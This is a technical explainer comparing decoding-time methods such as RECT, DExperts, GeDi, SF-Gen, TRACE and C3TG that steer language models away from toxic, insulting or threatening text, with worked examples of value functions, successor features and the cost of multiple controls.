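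The guarantee is limited because it applies to each token separately. If a token has a risk r of a bad ending, the chance that the model chooses it and the text then ends badly is at most (1 − r) × r, which never exceeds 25%. But these chances add up across tokens. Suppose there are ten possible tokens, each with a probability of 10% and an 80% risk of a bad ending. Every token is below its cap of 20%, so RECT doesn't change any of their probabilities, and the text ends badly 80% of the time.

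In practice, the developers used a stricter cap:

(1 + Q(s,a) − ε) / (1 − ε)

RECT removes any token whose probability of an acceptable ending is below the threshold ε. With ε at 0.3, it would remove all ten tokens in the example, and the model would need other candidates. RECT therefore samples from a fixed number of the most likely tokens rather than from a nucleus, which often contains only a few near-synonyms that may all be risky.

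### How RECT learns the value function

The developers took the first 11 tokens of online comments as prompts and generated ten continuations of each. They scored the continuations with a toxicity classifier and kept the most and least toxic one for each prompt, 312,000 texts in total. They then trained a network based on GPT-2 Small to estimate Q. The training target for the last token of a text is the reward, −1 or 0. For each earlier token, the target is the network's own estimate for the next token in that text. Over many updates, the final reward comes to influence the estimates for earlier tokens, back to the beginning of the text.

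This procedure is called SARSA. The better-known Q-learning would instead use the estimate for the *best* possible next token. That works poorly with a large vocabulary, because most tokens never follow a given text in the training data. Some of them would almost always have an estimate near zero, so the network would learn that nothing is risky.

With SARSA, Q describes how the training texts usually continued, so it can be low even when a bad ending is avoidable. This is probably better, because true dead ends must be rare in language. For example, "he grabbed her" can always continue with "suitcase by mistake". SARSA also makes 1 + Q an estimate of the expected attribute probability, which FUDGE also predicts. The estimate is likely to be too pessimistic for prompts that seldom lead to toxic text, because if only one of a prompt's ten continuations is toxic, it makes up half of that prompt's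 training examples.

Even if few texts are beyond rescue, intervening late can be much less effective. RECT's developers show this with a prompt in which a taxi driver drives away yelling. GPT-2 XL continued with a death threat that Perspective scored at 0.96. With RECT active from the first token, the score was 0.03. If GPT-2 XL had already written "I'm going to", RECT brought the score down to 0.05, but after "I'm going to kill" it reached only 0.44. Part of the 0.44 comes from the word "kill". Still, *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes the same tendency more generally. A language model that has written something partly unsafe tends to go on in the same way, and ordinary generation can't take tokens back.

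### How well RECT works

GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 83.2% of the toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. RECT reduced this to 60.3% with its threshold ε at 0.1 and to 18.5% with ε at 0.4, so the reduction depends heavily on the threshold.

RECT's developers also report that it produced toxic text for 6.0% of non-toxic prompts, against 11.8% for DExperts. However, the DExperts figure matches one that Liu and colleagues had published for a different base model, which produced toxic text for 52% of prompts without a guide, compared with 32% for RECT's base model. Relative to these baselines, the two methods reduced toxicity by almost the same amount, 77% for DExperts and 81% for RECT. RECT's developers later ran a fairer test, in which both methods steered GPT-2 Large on the same toxic prompts. Expected maximum toxicity was 0.38 with DExperts and 0.30 with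 RECT, but DExperts' text was more fluent, with a perplexity of 42 against 53.

A RECT guide also works with base models other than the one that wrote its training texts, as long as they share a vocabulary. On especially difficult prompts, a guide trained on GPT-2 XL's text reduced the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's share of toxic continuations from 53.8% to 4.9%. In theory, a value function describes the future behavior of one particular model, but GPT-2 XL and GPT-3 seem to produce toxic text after similar words.

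### Which guides estimate a value

In the 2024 conference version of their SF-Gen paper, Cao and colleagues argue that existing guides all fit RECT's pattern, in that each contains an action-value function, Q(s,a), that estimates how likely the finished text is to have the desired attribute. This description fits some methods better than others.

It fits RECT by design. It also fits CriticControl, which *Critic-Guided Decoding for Controlled Text Generation* (2022) introduced. CriticControl trains a *critic*, a network that predicts future reward, and raises the probability of words that increase the prediction. The paper presents being able to plug in a different critic for each attribute or reward as an advantage, but someone has to train each critic.

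The description also fits FUDGE, although FUDGE doesn't use reinforcement learning. Its classifier predicts the final label from an unfinished text, so it estimates an expected outcome. GeDi's model learns from whole labelled texts, so its classification of an unfinished text is ideally the probability that a text with this beginning belongs to the non-toxic class. Raising this probability to the power ω then distorts it.

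For DExperts the connection takes a short derivation. Suppose that the expert and anti-expert model their two kinds of text perfectly. Bayes' rule then gives

expert's probability / anti-expert's probability = odds(text with the token) / odds(text without it)

where the odds are the probability that the finished text will be non-toxic divided by the probability that it will be toxic. The odds without the token are the same for all candidates, so they disappear when the program rescales the probabilities. DExperts therefore multiplies each token's base probability by its odds raised to the power α. It does contain a value, but in a transformed and much harsher form. With the same forecasts of 40% for "her" and 95% for "his", the odds are 0.67 and 19. At α = 2, "her" would keep a probability of just 0.3%, compared with 40% under RECT's cap and about 50% under FUDGE's rule. Real fine-tuned models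 estimate these odds only roughly, since they also differ in style and topic.

PPLM fits this group least well because it never assigns a value to each candidate token. Its classifier classifies the hidden states of the text so far, and the gradient changes all the next-token probabilities together. The RECT paper lists PPLM among the methods that can't foresee a text turning toxic after a harmless token. PPLM is still static, because its classifier works only for the subject of control it was trained on.

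### Why a value function cannot change its reward

A value is an average over possible endings, so it doesn't preserve which endings were likely. In an invented example, the next token after "Come here again and" could be "you're", which leads to an insult in 20% of texts, or "I'll", which leads to a threat in 20% of texts. A guide for toxicity in general has a reward of −1 for either ending.

| Next token | Insult | Threat | Q if both are unwanted | Q if only threats are unwanted |
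|---|---|---|---|---|
| you're | 20% | 0% | −0.2 | 0 |
| I'll | 0% | 20% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Now an operator decides to allow insults and prohibit only threats. The old guide gives −0.2 to both "you're" and "I'll", but the new values should be 0 for "you're" and −0.2 for "I'll". No formula that receives only the old value can produce both. FUDGE's forecast, GeDi's class probability and the ratio in DExperts have the same problem, because each reduces a token's possible futures to one number.

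A new subject needs new training, even if the developer can reuse earlier work. The inner layers of the neural network that produces the number could still distinguish insults from threats, in which case the developer might need to train only a new output layer. But the old reward treats insults and threats identically, so the training does not require the network to distinguish them. The developer can also keep the generated texts, score them with a new classifier and train the guide again.

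RECT's results show that a guide can be much less effective on a subject its reward covers poorly. On especially difficult prompts, a guide trained for general toxicity reduced the share of GPT-2 XL's continuations that were toxic from 61.1% to 10.1%, but threats fell only from 16.2% to 8.3%. The developers suspect that the classifier supplying the reward was the cause, because only 0.3% of the comments in its training data were threats. When they later trained a separate RECT guide for threats, the expected maximum threat score of GPT-2 Large fell from 0.30 to 0.05. The two results are not directly comparable because the base models, prompts and measures differed, but they fit the developers' explanation.

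The general guide did work on related subjects, reducing profanity from 53.5% to 12.8% and identity attacks from 18.2% to 4.9%. An operator who wants to avoid all of these may need only one guide. But the general guide doesn't suit the crime novelist, who needs swearing but might not want slurs, because it suppresses both.

A guide could handle the operator's change of mind if it stored the insult and threat columns of the table separately. It could then compute either value of Q by adding up the columns that count as unwanted. Reinforcement learning has a general version of this idea, called *successor features*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Distributional Successor Features Enable Zero-Shot Policy Optimization* that these features describe which states a policy will reach in the long run, so evaluating the policy under a new reward takes only a linear regression. SF-Gen applies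 this to language models. The stored columns still have to cover the new subject, so a guide that stored only insults and threats could not compute a value for encouragement of self-harm.

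## What a new subject costs, and what several subjects cost at once

With a static method, a developer needs labelled examples and new training for each new subject, and has to test the result. If several subjects apply at once, the guides take up memory and slow generation down, and they can weaken each other's control.

### Labels and testing

For a rare subject, labeling data may cost more than training. Liu and colleagues trained a toxicity guide on only about 650 toxic comments. But threats made up only 0.3% of the training data for RECT's classifier, and at that rate a developer would have to search about 217,000 comments to find 650 threats. An existing classifier such as Perspective can do this search, but Perspective has no score for encouragement of self-harm. An operator who adds that subject must write a definition and find people, or another language model, to apply it.

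A model that learns several subjects together needs texts that are each labeled for every subject. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Extensible Plug-and-Play Method for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* that such data is hard to obtain.

Controlling several subjects also requires more testing. The usual RealToxicityPrompts test takes 250,000 texts for each setting of a method, 25 for each of 10,000 prompts. Suppose a service lets customers switch seven subjects on and off. There are 127 ways to switch on at least one, so a full test of every combination would take almost 32 million texts. Testing the subjects alone and in pairs would take 7 million, but it would miss problems that appear only with three or more. Even a method that needs no training for a new subject needs this testing.

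### Training and decoding times

Weng and colleagues compare how long several methods take to train for a new subject and how much they slow generation down:

| Method | Training for each new subject | Generation time (base model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | 16 hours | not listed |
| GeDi | 5 hours | 2–3 |
| DExperts | 3 minutes to 16 hours | 2–3 |
| Mix and Match | 2 hours | 7.5 |
| MuCoLa | not listed | 15–20 |
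| PPLM | not listed | 40 |
| Prompting | none | about 3 |
| TRACE | 10 seconds | 1.1 |

DAPT adds nothing to generation time. Mix and Match and MuCoLa are slow because they revise a whole sentence many times, and PPLM is slow because it computes gradients for every token. Prompting takes longer than plain generation because the model also processes the instructions and examples.

These figures support only rough comparisons. Weng and colleagues took most of them from earlier papers and GeDi's code repository, whose developers had used different graphics processors. The three-minute figure for DExperts comes from Liu and colleagues' small-data experiment, so the range covers very different amounts of training. In this table, PPLM is 13 to 20 times slower than GeDi, but Cao and colleagues cite GeDi's developers as reporting that it is about 30 times slower.

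TRACE is Weng and colleagues' own method. It approximates the base model's likely continuations once, and each new subject then needs only a small classifier. The ten seconds cover training that classifier, but not obtaining the labels or the one-time preparation. For GPT-2 Large, that preparation took about 18 hours to sample texts and 2 hours to train on them. TRACE saves enough time to make up for those 20 hours by the fourth subject when compared with GeDi, which takes five hours per subject. It would need about 400 subjects when compared with DExperts, which takes three minutes per subject.

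### From one subject to seven

For *k* subjects, separate guides require *k* training runs, and all *k* guides have to be in memory if all the subjects apply at once. Each guide also has to process the text at every step. If the guides run one after another, the time per token is roughly

base model's time × (1 + k × m × c)

where *m* is the number of passes that each guide needs and *c* is the duration of one such pass relative to a pass through the base model. RECT needs one pass per subject, while DExperts needs two.

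A developer could instead retrain the base model for each combination of subjects. This adds no passes, but k subjects have 2^k − 1 possible combinations.

| | 1 subject | 3 subjects | 7 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate guides: training runs | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Separate guides: extra passes per token | 1 or 2 | 3 or 6 | 7 or 14 |
| Time with two large passes per subject (c = 1) | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Time with one small pass per subject (c = 1/3) | 1.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
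| Retrained models: training runs for all combinations | 1 | 7 | 127 |
| Retrained models: extra passes per token | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two time rows are estimates, the upper for DExperts with guides as large as the base model and the lower for a GPT-2 Small guide next to GPT-2 Large, which has three times as many layers. An expert and its anti-expert count as one training run in the table. If all subjects could share one expert, DExperts would need *k* + 1 passes instead of 2*k*, but nobody in these comparisons has tried that.

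Training a model for each of the 127 combinations of seven subjects would take 85 days on one processor at DAPT's 16 hours per run, and an eighth subject would add 128 combinations. Few services would offer them all. For example, an operator with one set of rules for adults and another for children needs only two models.

A developer could also train a single guide on the combined reward for all seven subjects. Cao and colleagues reject this option because nobody could then remove a subject during generation. Their method, SF-Gen, shares one network among the subjects and stores a list of 64 reward weights for each. Based on its published dimensions, the network has about 230 million parameters, with 124 million in GPT-2 Small and most of the rest in an enlarged output layer. Seven RECT guides have at least 870 million in total, or about 124 million each, so SF-Gen uses less memory with as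 few as two subjects. Each additional subject adds about 3 million multiplications per token in SF-Gen, while another RECT guide adds well over 100 million.

Cao and colleagues compared speeds by generating 256 words on one A100 graphics processor and averaging five runs. SF-Gen was slightly slower than RECT with one subject, but became faster as they added subjects. The seven separate RECT guides controlled six of the seven subjects slightly better, with expected maximum scores 0.02 to 0.05 lower than SF-Gen's. SF-Gen did better on severe toxicity, by 0.02.

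### When the cost becomes prohibitive

When each subject has its own guide, training time grows in proportion to the number of subjects. Seven DExperts guides at three minutes each would take 21 minutes to train, and seven GeDi guides would take 35 hours, which is little for a company that runs a language model commercially. Cao and colleagues write that controlling several subjects at once "can quickly become prohibitive", but with separate guides, the training time for seven subjects is prohibitive only if one guide already takes a long time to train.

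Memory depends on the size of the guides relative to the base model. Seven pairs of GPT-2 Large guides have 14 times as many parameters as the GPT-2 Large model they steer. But seven GPT-2 Small guides would add only 0.5% to the 175 billion parameters of GPT-3, which RECT has already steered with a small guide.

Adapters, small trainable additions to a frozen model, can replace full retraining. One kind, the *prefix*, is a short list of trained vectors that the model's attention layers process along with the text. Huang and colleagues built a system that controlled the sentiment and topic of restaurant reviews, then added control over tense and finally over keywords. Training a separate prefix took 6.4 hours for tense and 2.8 hours for keywords, whereas a method that trains all its controls together took 30 hours to add tense.

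The delay during generation also need not grow with each subject. The guides all receive the same text and don't depend on each other's output, so they can run at the same time on separate processors, and the program waits only for the slowest one. There is little evidence of this in practice. *C3TG* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports processing all the requested subjects together in one forward and backward pass per generation step. The only saving it quantifies is a 40% cut in decoding time from stopping early, which doesn't show how the time changes with the number of subjects. Parallel guides also use as much total computation as sequential ones, so adding guides still reduces the number of requests a busy server can handle.

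The claim is most convincing when the guides are as large as the base model, or when every user wants a different subject. Weng and colleagues made GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2B imitate 76 characters, including Abraham Lincoln and Thor, using about 300 question-and-answer pairs for each. The 76 characters would take almost 16 days at GeDi's five hours per subject, and under four hours at DExperts' three minutes. TRACE's classifiers took about four minutes in total. Generation is no slower than with a single character, because only one is active at a time.

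Retraining for every combination of many subjects can also fairly be called "prohibitive." But an operator with a few fixed subjects and a large base model can reasonably train a separate small guide for each subject.

### Overlapping and competing subjects

Additional processors can make seven guides run almost as fast as one, but they don't correct errors in the combined probabilities. Overlap between subjects can cause such errors. In an invented example, half of the texts that follow a certain word contain an insult, and only those texts are toxic, so the chance that a text contains neither an insult nor anything toxic is 50%. But multiplying the probabilities from perfect guides for insults and toxicity would halve the word's probability twice, leaving a quarter of it. If all seven Perspective scores responded to the same insults, the word would keep less than 1% of its probability before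 rescaling.

Controlling one subject can also weaken control of another. Huang and colleagues used GeDi to write restaurant reviews with a requested sentiment and a requested cuisine (American, Mexican or Asian). With one control at a time, classifiers found the right sentiment in 99% of reviews and the right cuisine in 97%. With both controls, sentiment stayed at 99%, but cuisine fell to 51%, and perplexity, already high at 364, rose to 617. The sentiment guidance seems to have outweighed the cuisine guidance. Even the sentiment score is doubtful, because human raters gave GeDi only 1.67 out of 5 for sentiment. Huang and colleagues suggest that its reviews were often ambivalent and poorly written.

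*A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* (Gu, Feng and colleagues, 2022) explains this geometrically. It represents each sentence as a point, so that all positive sentences form one cloud and all business news forms another. On this account, training a control for one attribute amounts to finding the centre of its cloud, and combining two controls amounts to taking a point between the centres. This works if the clouds are symmetrical and overlap in the middle. But positive business news may lie at the sparse edges of both clouds, far from the midpoint, and the combined control then produces sentences that are neither clearly positive nor clearly about business.

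Their method searches for the overlap directly. An encoder turns each training sentence into a point, and a small network turns the point into a prefix that makes a frozen language model reproduce the sentence. Training also separates the attributes within a category, such as positive and negative. Another training objective pulls the centres of the datasets together. Without that objective, the model might separate sentences by source rather than by attribute, because the sentiment examples are film reviews, the topic examples are news and the toxicity examples are online comments.

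To combine attributes, the program starts from several candidate points. For each candidate, it finds the *K* nearest training sentences with each requested attribute and moves the candidate to the average of their positions. After several rounds, it chooses the best candidate and converts it into a prefix for the base model, which then writes as usual.

Varying *K* tests the explanation directly. At *K* = 5,000, the search includes every training sentence with a given attribute, so it ends at the midpoint between the centres, and success averaged 75.5% over sentiment, topic and non-toxicity. With the same trained network and *K* = 200, the average was 87.4%. Success fell again at very small values and the results were unstable, probably because a few unusual sentences had too much influence.

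The gain was largest for rare combinations. This table gives the percentage of texts about business, as judged by a classifier, when Gu and colleagues also asked for non-toxic text and a sentiment:

| Method | Business only | Business and negative | Business and positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeDi | 75.7 | 75.7 | 54.3 |
| Contrastive Prefix (an earlier prefix method) | 93.5 | 79.2 | 41.7 |
| Gu and colleagues | 93.5 | 96.7 | 91.7 |

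The 93.5 for business alone comes from an ordinary prefix, the baseline for both prefix methods. Adding "negative" lowered the score less than adding "positive" did, probably because business news is often negative, but Contrastive Prefix still lost 14 points.

The results are weaker for safety. Gu and colleagues did not choose prompts that provoke toxic text, and every method scored at least 84.9% on non-toxicity. Their method reached 90.7%, below GeDi's 94.2%, although human raters slightly preferred Gu's method on this measure. Non-toxicity fell to between 80% and 84% when they asked for negative texts about world news, sport or science. An operator who wants harsh criticism without abuse would face a similar difficulty.

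The method is also slow to extend, because all attributes share one space of points. Huang and colleagues took 30 hours to extend this jointly trained method to tense. It reduces interference but remains static.

### How prefixes disturb each other

Huang and colleagues wanted to keep training each control separately, so they measured what goes wrong when separately trained controls meet. They compared the model's hidden states under two conditions. In one, the two controls had learned separately. In the other, they had learned together from texts with both labels. The interference at a layer is the distance between the two results:

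interference ≈ ‖H(x, separate controls) − H(x, jointly trained controls)‖

where *x* is the layer's input and *H* its output. The definition assumes that jointly trained controls hardly interfere, since they have learned to work together.

For prefixes, Huang and colleagues derive a lower bound:

interference > α‖Δh₁‖ + β‖Δh₂‖

Δh₁ and Δh₂ grow as the vectors of their prefixes grow, and α and β lie between 0 and 1. The interference comes from the attention layers. Attention divides a fixed total weight among the text and the prefixes, so a second prefix takes some of that weight from the first. The next layer then receives a changed input and adds its own pair of prefixes. In measurements on a 12-layer model, interference grew from layer to layer. Prompt-tuning, which adds vectors only at the input, caused much less interference but had too few trainable parameters to control the text well.

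Their alternative, Prompt Gating, also adds trained vectors in every layer, but places them after the attention step, where they can't compete for attention directly. It limits the vectors' size by multiplying them by *gates*, learned numbers between 0 and 1. Smaller vectors reduce the lower bound on interference, but this doesn't prove that interference will fall, because it can stay above the bound. The experiments provide better evidence. Without the limit on the gates, the share of reviews with the right sentiment fell from 84.8% to 76.5%, and the share with the right cuisine from 75.0% to 61.0%.

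The next table shows how control of sentiment and cuisine weakened as Huang and colleagues added tense and then keywords:

| Controls active | Prefix-tuning: sentiment | Prefix-tuning: cuisine | Prompt Gating: sentiment | Prompt Gating: cuisine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.8% | 78.5% | 95.7% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 47.5% | 69.1% | 84.8% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 44.9% | 54.4% | 76.9% | 62.7% |
| 4 | 37.3% | 32.5% | 75.3% | 62.5% |

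With two ordinary prefixes, sentiment accuracy was already no better than chance. Prompt Gating did much better, but its separate percentages overstate how often a review meets every control. With three controls, it got the tense right in 62.2% of reviews. If the errors were independent, only about 30% of reviews would have the right sentiment, cuisine and tense together. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some interference remains and limits how many controls can work at once. They expect four or five to be enough for most uses, which is fewer than Perspective's seven subjects.

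Other light adapters have the same problem. In a German–English translation task, Huang and colleagues combined controls for keywords and tense with a third that supplied a French version of the sentence. With LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the attention layers, combining the controls reduced average success on keywords and tense by 24 percentage points. Translation quality fell from 36.2 to 25.0 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. With parallel adapters, which are small extra layers beside the original ones, success fell by 30 points. With Prompt Gating, success fell by 1.4 points and translation quality hardly declined.

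None of these tests involved toxicity, so it is uncertain how much two safety controls would interfere with each other. Bans on insults and threats may be easier to combine than requests for a sentiment and a cuisine, which must both be present, because most ordinary sentences already contain neither insults nor threats. Overlapping bans can still suppress harmless words too strongly, as in the example with insults and toxicity.

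### Penalising conflicts between subjects

After the model has written a draft, C3TG adds a correction stage to deal with conflicts. Li and colleagues use it to control emotion, style, tone, topic and toxicity. A user can ask for specific strengths, such as 0.9 for joy and 0.85 for humour.

To write the draft, they fine-tune a separate copy of the language model Llama 2 for each attribute. At every step, the program combines the copies' probabilities for the next token as a weighted geometric mean:

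new probability ∝ Q₁^(λ₁/Λ) × Q₂^(λ₂/Λ) × … × Qₙ^(λₙ/Λ)

Here Qᵢ is the probability from the model for attribute *i*, λᵢ is the weight the user gives that attribute, and Λ is the sum of the weights. This distribution minimizes the weighted sum of its KL divergences from the separate models.

The exponents always add to one, so each new attribute reduces the influence of the others. Suppose the non-toxic model gives a slur a probability of 0.1%, while every other model gives it 5%. With equal weights, the combined value before rescaling is 0.7% with one other model and 1.9% with three. Asking for humour, courage and a professional tone would therefore weaken the protection against slurs, unless the user gave non-toxicity more weight.

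After the draft, small classifiers score the whole text for each attribute, and the program computes an *energy*, which should be as low as possible:

E(x) = Σ αᵢ |Cᵢ(x) − Tᵢ| + Σ βⱼ |Cⱼ(x) − Cⱼ(previous draft)|

Cᵢ(x) is the classifier's score for attribute *i* and Tᵢ is the requested strength. The first sum measures how far the text is from the user's targets. The second penalises changes in attributes that the current rewrite should leave alone. The user supplies the weights α, while β depends on how strongly the attributes tend to change together.

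Another copy of Llama 2 turns these scores into rewriting instructions, such as strengthening the theme of courage while keeping the tone pleasant. The rewriting starts with the attribute furthest from its target, then corrects the balance, and finally makes small adjustments. The program stops when the energy is at most 0.025. If it runs out of attempts first, it returns the best text. In an example about life as a journey, the energy fell from 1.225 after the first rewrite to 0.565 after the third, still well above the threshold.

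Li and colleagues tested one conflicting pair, fear at 0.7 with joy at 1.0, and one overlapping pair, romance and love at 0.7 each. They compared C3TG with plain prompting and with Model Arithmetic, which combines the outputs of several models. The error is the average distance from the requested strengths, and drift is the average change in all the other attributes:

| Method | Error, conflicting pair | Drift, conflicting pair | Error, overlapping pair | Drift, overlapping pair |
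|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Arithmetic | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Prompting | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| C3TG | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

Two pairs are a small sample, and neither involves a safety subject. The test without the second sum, the penalty term, is more relevant to safety. On short everyday stories, removing the penalty reduced attribute accuracy from 90% to 78% and raised toxicity from 0.12 to 0.36, almost as high as the 0.38 that Li and colleagues measured without rewriting. Rewriting a text to make it funnier or more joyful can apparently undo earlier reductions in toxicity unless something penalises the change.

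The correction stage raised accuracy from 65% without rewriting to 74% after one round, 86% after two and 90% with the full procedure. Each round takes time because the model has to generate the text again, and the user can't see the final version until the last round is done. C3TG reduces conflicts between subjects, but it still needs a newly fine-tuned Llama 2 for every attribute.

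## Learning the model's likely futures once with successor features

Each of RECT's seven guides has to learn how the base model tends to continue a text and whether the finished text contains the guide's subject, such as an insult or a threat. Only the second differs between guides. SF-Gen, Cao and colleagues' method, learns the first once and describes each subject with a list of 64 numbers, so switching from insults to threats means swapping one list for another.

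### From visited states to features

The idea goes back to 1993, when the neuroscientist Peter Dayan introduced the *successor representation*. An ordinary value function stores the total reward that an agent can expect after each action. Dayan's version stores how often the agent can expect to visit every state. In the notation of *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026), it is roughly

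M(s,a,s′) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × (1 if the agent is in state s′ at time t, otherwise 0)

Here s is the current state and a is the chosen action. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives later visits less weight. Multiplying M by the reward in each state and adding the results gives the action's value. For a rat in a maze, M would list how often the rat will pass through each room. If someone moves the food, M stays correct until the rat changes its habits, and only the rewards need updating.

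Text has far too many states for such a table, because every different passage is a state of its own. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each step with a short list of *features*, written φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r = φᵀw = φ₁w₁ + φ₂w₂ + … + φ_d w_d

One of their examples is a producer whose output is fairly stable while prices vary. The features are the quantities of each good, and the reward weights w are the prices. Someone who has forecast the quantities once can calculate the income at any prices.

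The same separation works for the value function, in three steps:

Q(s,a) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

= E[φ₁ᵀw + γφ₂ᵀw + γ²φ₃ᵀw + …]

= E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]ᵀw = ψ(s,a)ᵀw

The first line defines Q as an expected total. The second replaces each reward with its weighted sum. The third moves w outside the expectation because w is the same at every step. The remaining expectation, ψ, is the list of *successor features*, the features that the agent can expect to collect from now on. ψ depends on how the agent behaves but contains no reward, so a new task needs only a new w.

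### Moving the reward to the end of the text

To apply this to text, Cao and colleagues treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the base model as the agent's policy. They keep RECT's reward, which is −1 for an undesired finished text and 0 at every other step. With this reward, φᵀw for a sentence that becomes an insult would have to stay at exactly 0 through "You are such a" and everything after it, then jump to −1 when the sentence stops. Cao and colleagues consider learning w this way hopeless.

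They therefore require r = φᵀw only for finished texts. They also set γ to 1, so that an insult counts just as much at the end of a long sentence as at the end of a short one. The long sum then shrinks to its last term:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ(finished text)]

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)ᵀw

In this version, ψ is the average of the feature lists of all the texts the base model might write after choosing token a. It contains the part of the sum over continuations that takes a lot of computation, while w contains the part that changes with the subject. The features of an unfinished text can be anything.

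A network can learn ψ from one token to the next, using the recursion

ψ(s,a) = φ(s′) if s′ is a finished text

ψ(s,a) = Σ π(a′|s′) × ψ(s′,a′) otherwise

where s′ is the text with token a added, and the sum runs over every possible next token a′.

In their 2023 preprint, Cao and colleagues derive this recursion with an invalid step. They start from an equation for ψᵀw, which is a single number, and drop w from both sides on the assumption that none of its components is zero. Even then, different lists can have the same weighted sum. If w is (−1, −1), both (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) give −0.2. Any ψ that satisfies the recursion does give the right value for every w, but the equation for one subject doesn't imply the recursion.

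The gap does not harm the method, because we can define ψ as the average features of the finished text, and the recursion follows from that definition. The stricter requirement also makes ψ reusable. For example, if (0.2, 0) represents a risk of insults and (0, 0.2) an equal risk of threats, ψ has to distinguish between them, but a RECT guide does not.

Cao and colleagues tried training ψ with Monte Carlo and with SARSA, as in RECT. Monte Carlo training uses the features of the finished text as the target for every token in it. They expected it to do better because adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. But the choice of token is random, so the ending can still vary a great deal, and they saw no substantial difference between the two methods. The detoxification results come from SARSA.

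Successor features make SF-Gen faster, because one pass through a small network replaces sampling many continuations for every candidate token. Zhu and colleagues present successor features as a way to avoid the errors that build up when a learned model of the world simulates the future step by step. That advantage hardly applies to text, because the base model already simulates its own continuations exactly.

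### Two networks and a smaller output layer

SF-Gen uses two copies of GPT-2 Small, each with a new output layer. The first computes φ: it reads a finished text and turns the 768 numbers in its last hidden state into 64 features. Cao and colleagues trained it on continuations that GPT-2 Large had written for RealToxicityPrompts, after setting aside 10,000 toxic prompts for testing. Perspective supplied the labels. Training adjusts the features and the seven lists of reward weights together to minimise

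Σ over subjects j, Σ over texts i, of (φ(text i)ᵀwⱼ − rⱼ(text i))²

The second network computes ψ. For each remaining prompt, Cao and colleagues drew four of GPT-2 Large's 25 continuations at random, for a total of about 360,000 texts. Unlike RECT's selection of extremes, a random draw doesn't exaggerate how common toxic endings are.

The ψ network has a much larger job than a RECT guide. It has to predict 64 features for each of 50,257 possible next tokens, or more than 3.2 million numbers at every step. An ordinary output layer would need 768 × 50,257 × 64 parameters, about 2.5 billion, which is over three times the size of GPT-2 Large. Cao and colleagues split this layer in two. The first part compresses the 768 numbers to 32, and the second expands the 32 to 3.2 million:

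768 × 32 + 32 × 50,257 × 64 ≈ 103 million parameters

That is a 96% reduction, but whatever the network has inferred about the text so far must pass through 32 numbers. A RECT guide built on the same GPT-2 Small can use all 768 to predict the values for its one subject.

During generation, only the ψ network runs beside the base model. To add a new subject, a developer collects finished texts with labels for that subject, computes their features with the φ network and fits 64 weights by linear regression, without retraining either network. If the boundary of an old subject moves, as Perspective's did, the developer can refit its weights in the same way. The program can also load different saved lists of weights for different conversations, such as one with a novelist and the next with a ten-year-old.

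### Three tokens and two subjects

Suppose there are only two features: φ₁ is 1 if the finished text is hostile to someone, and φ₂ is 1 if it announces physical harm. A harmless text then has the features (0, 0), an insult (1, 0) and a threat (1, 1). The weights (−1, 1) give insults a reward of −1 and the other two texts 0. The weights (0, −1) give threats a reward of −1 and the other two texts 0.

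Suppose that the text so far is "Come here again and", and that three tokens can follow:

| Next token | Base probability | Ends in an insult | Ends in a threat | ψ | Q for insults | Q for threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'll | 50% | 10% | 60% | (0.70, 0.60) | −0.10 | −0.60 |
| you're | 30% | 50% | 10% | (0.60, 0.10) | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| we'll | 20% | 5% | 5% | (0.10, 0.05) | −0.05 | −0.05 |

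After "I'll", 70% of the endings are hostile and 60% announce harm. The value for insults is therefore 0.70 × (−1) + 0.60 × 1 = −0.10. An operator who wanted to avoid all hostility could use the weights (−1, 0) and get −0.70, −0.60 and −0.10 for the three tokens from the same ψ.

Like RECT, SF-Gen uses these values to cap each token's probability at 1 + Q. This is enough for one subject, but with two subjects "I'll" has two values, −0.10 and −0.60, and the program needs a single cap.

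### Why SF-Gen takes the minimum

Adding the rewards for two subjects would give a text that is both an insult and a threat a reward of −2, but the cap makes sense only if rewards stay between −1 and 0. Dividing the sum by the number of subjects fixes the range, and the combined value becomes the average of the separate ones. For "I'll", the average is −0.35, so the cap would be 0.65. Its base probability of 0.50 is below that cap, so the program would leave it unchanged, even though 60% of its endings are threats.

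The dilution gets worse with more subjects. A token that always leads to a threat but never to any of the other six kinds of harm has an average value of −1/7 over the seven subjects, which gives a cap of 0.86.

Cao and colleagues therefore take the lowest value:

Q = min(Q₁, Q₂, …, Q_k)

For "I'll" this is −0.60, and the cap is 0.40. The combined cap is never looser than the cap for any single subject, so RECT's condition for each subject still holds. Adding or removing a subject changes only the set from which the program takes the minimum, starting at the next token.

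| Next token | Base probability | Cap from the average | Cap from the minimum | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I'll | 50% | 0.65 | 0.40 | 40% |
| you're | 30% | 0.70 | 0.50 | 36% |
| we'll | 20% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 24% |

The last column shows the result if the program divides the ten percentage points taken from "I'll" among the other tokens in proportion to their base probabilities. The overall chance of a threat falls from 34% to 29%, but the chance of an insult rises from 21% to 23%, because "you're" is still below its cap and gains probability. Cao and colleagues write that the minimum guarantees the condition for all subjects. This is true of each token's cap, but it doesn't mean that every kind of harm becomes less frequent.

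Taking the minimum avoids the double counting that occurs when separate guides for overlapping subjects multiply their forecasts. If the same half of a token's endings is both insulting and toxic, the cap is correctly 0.5.

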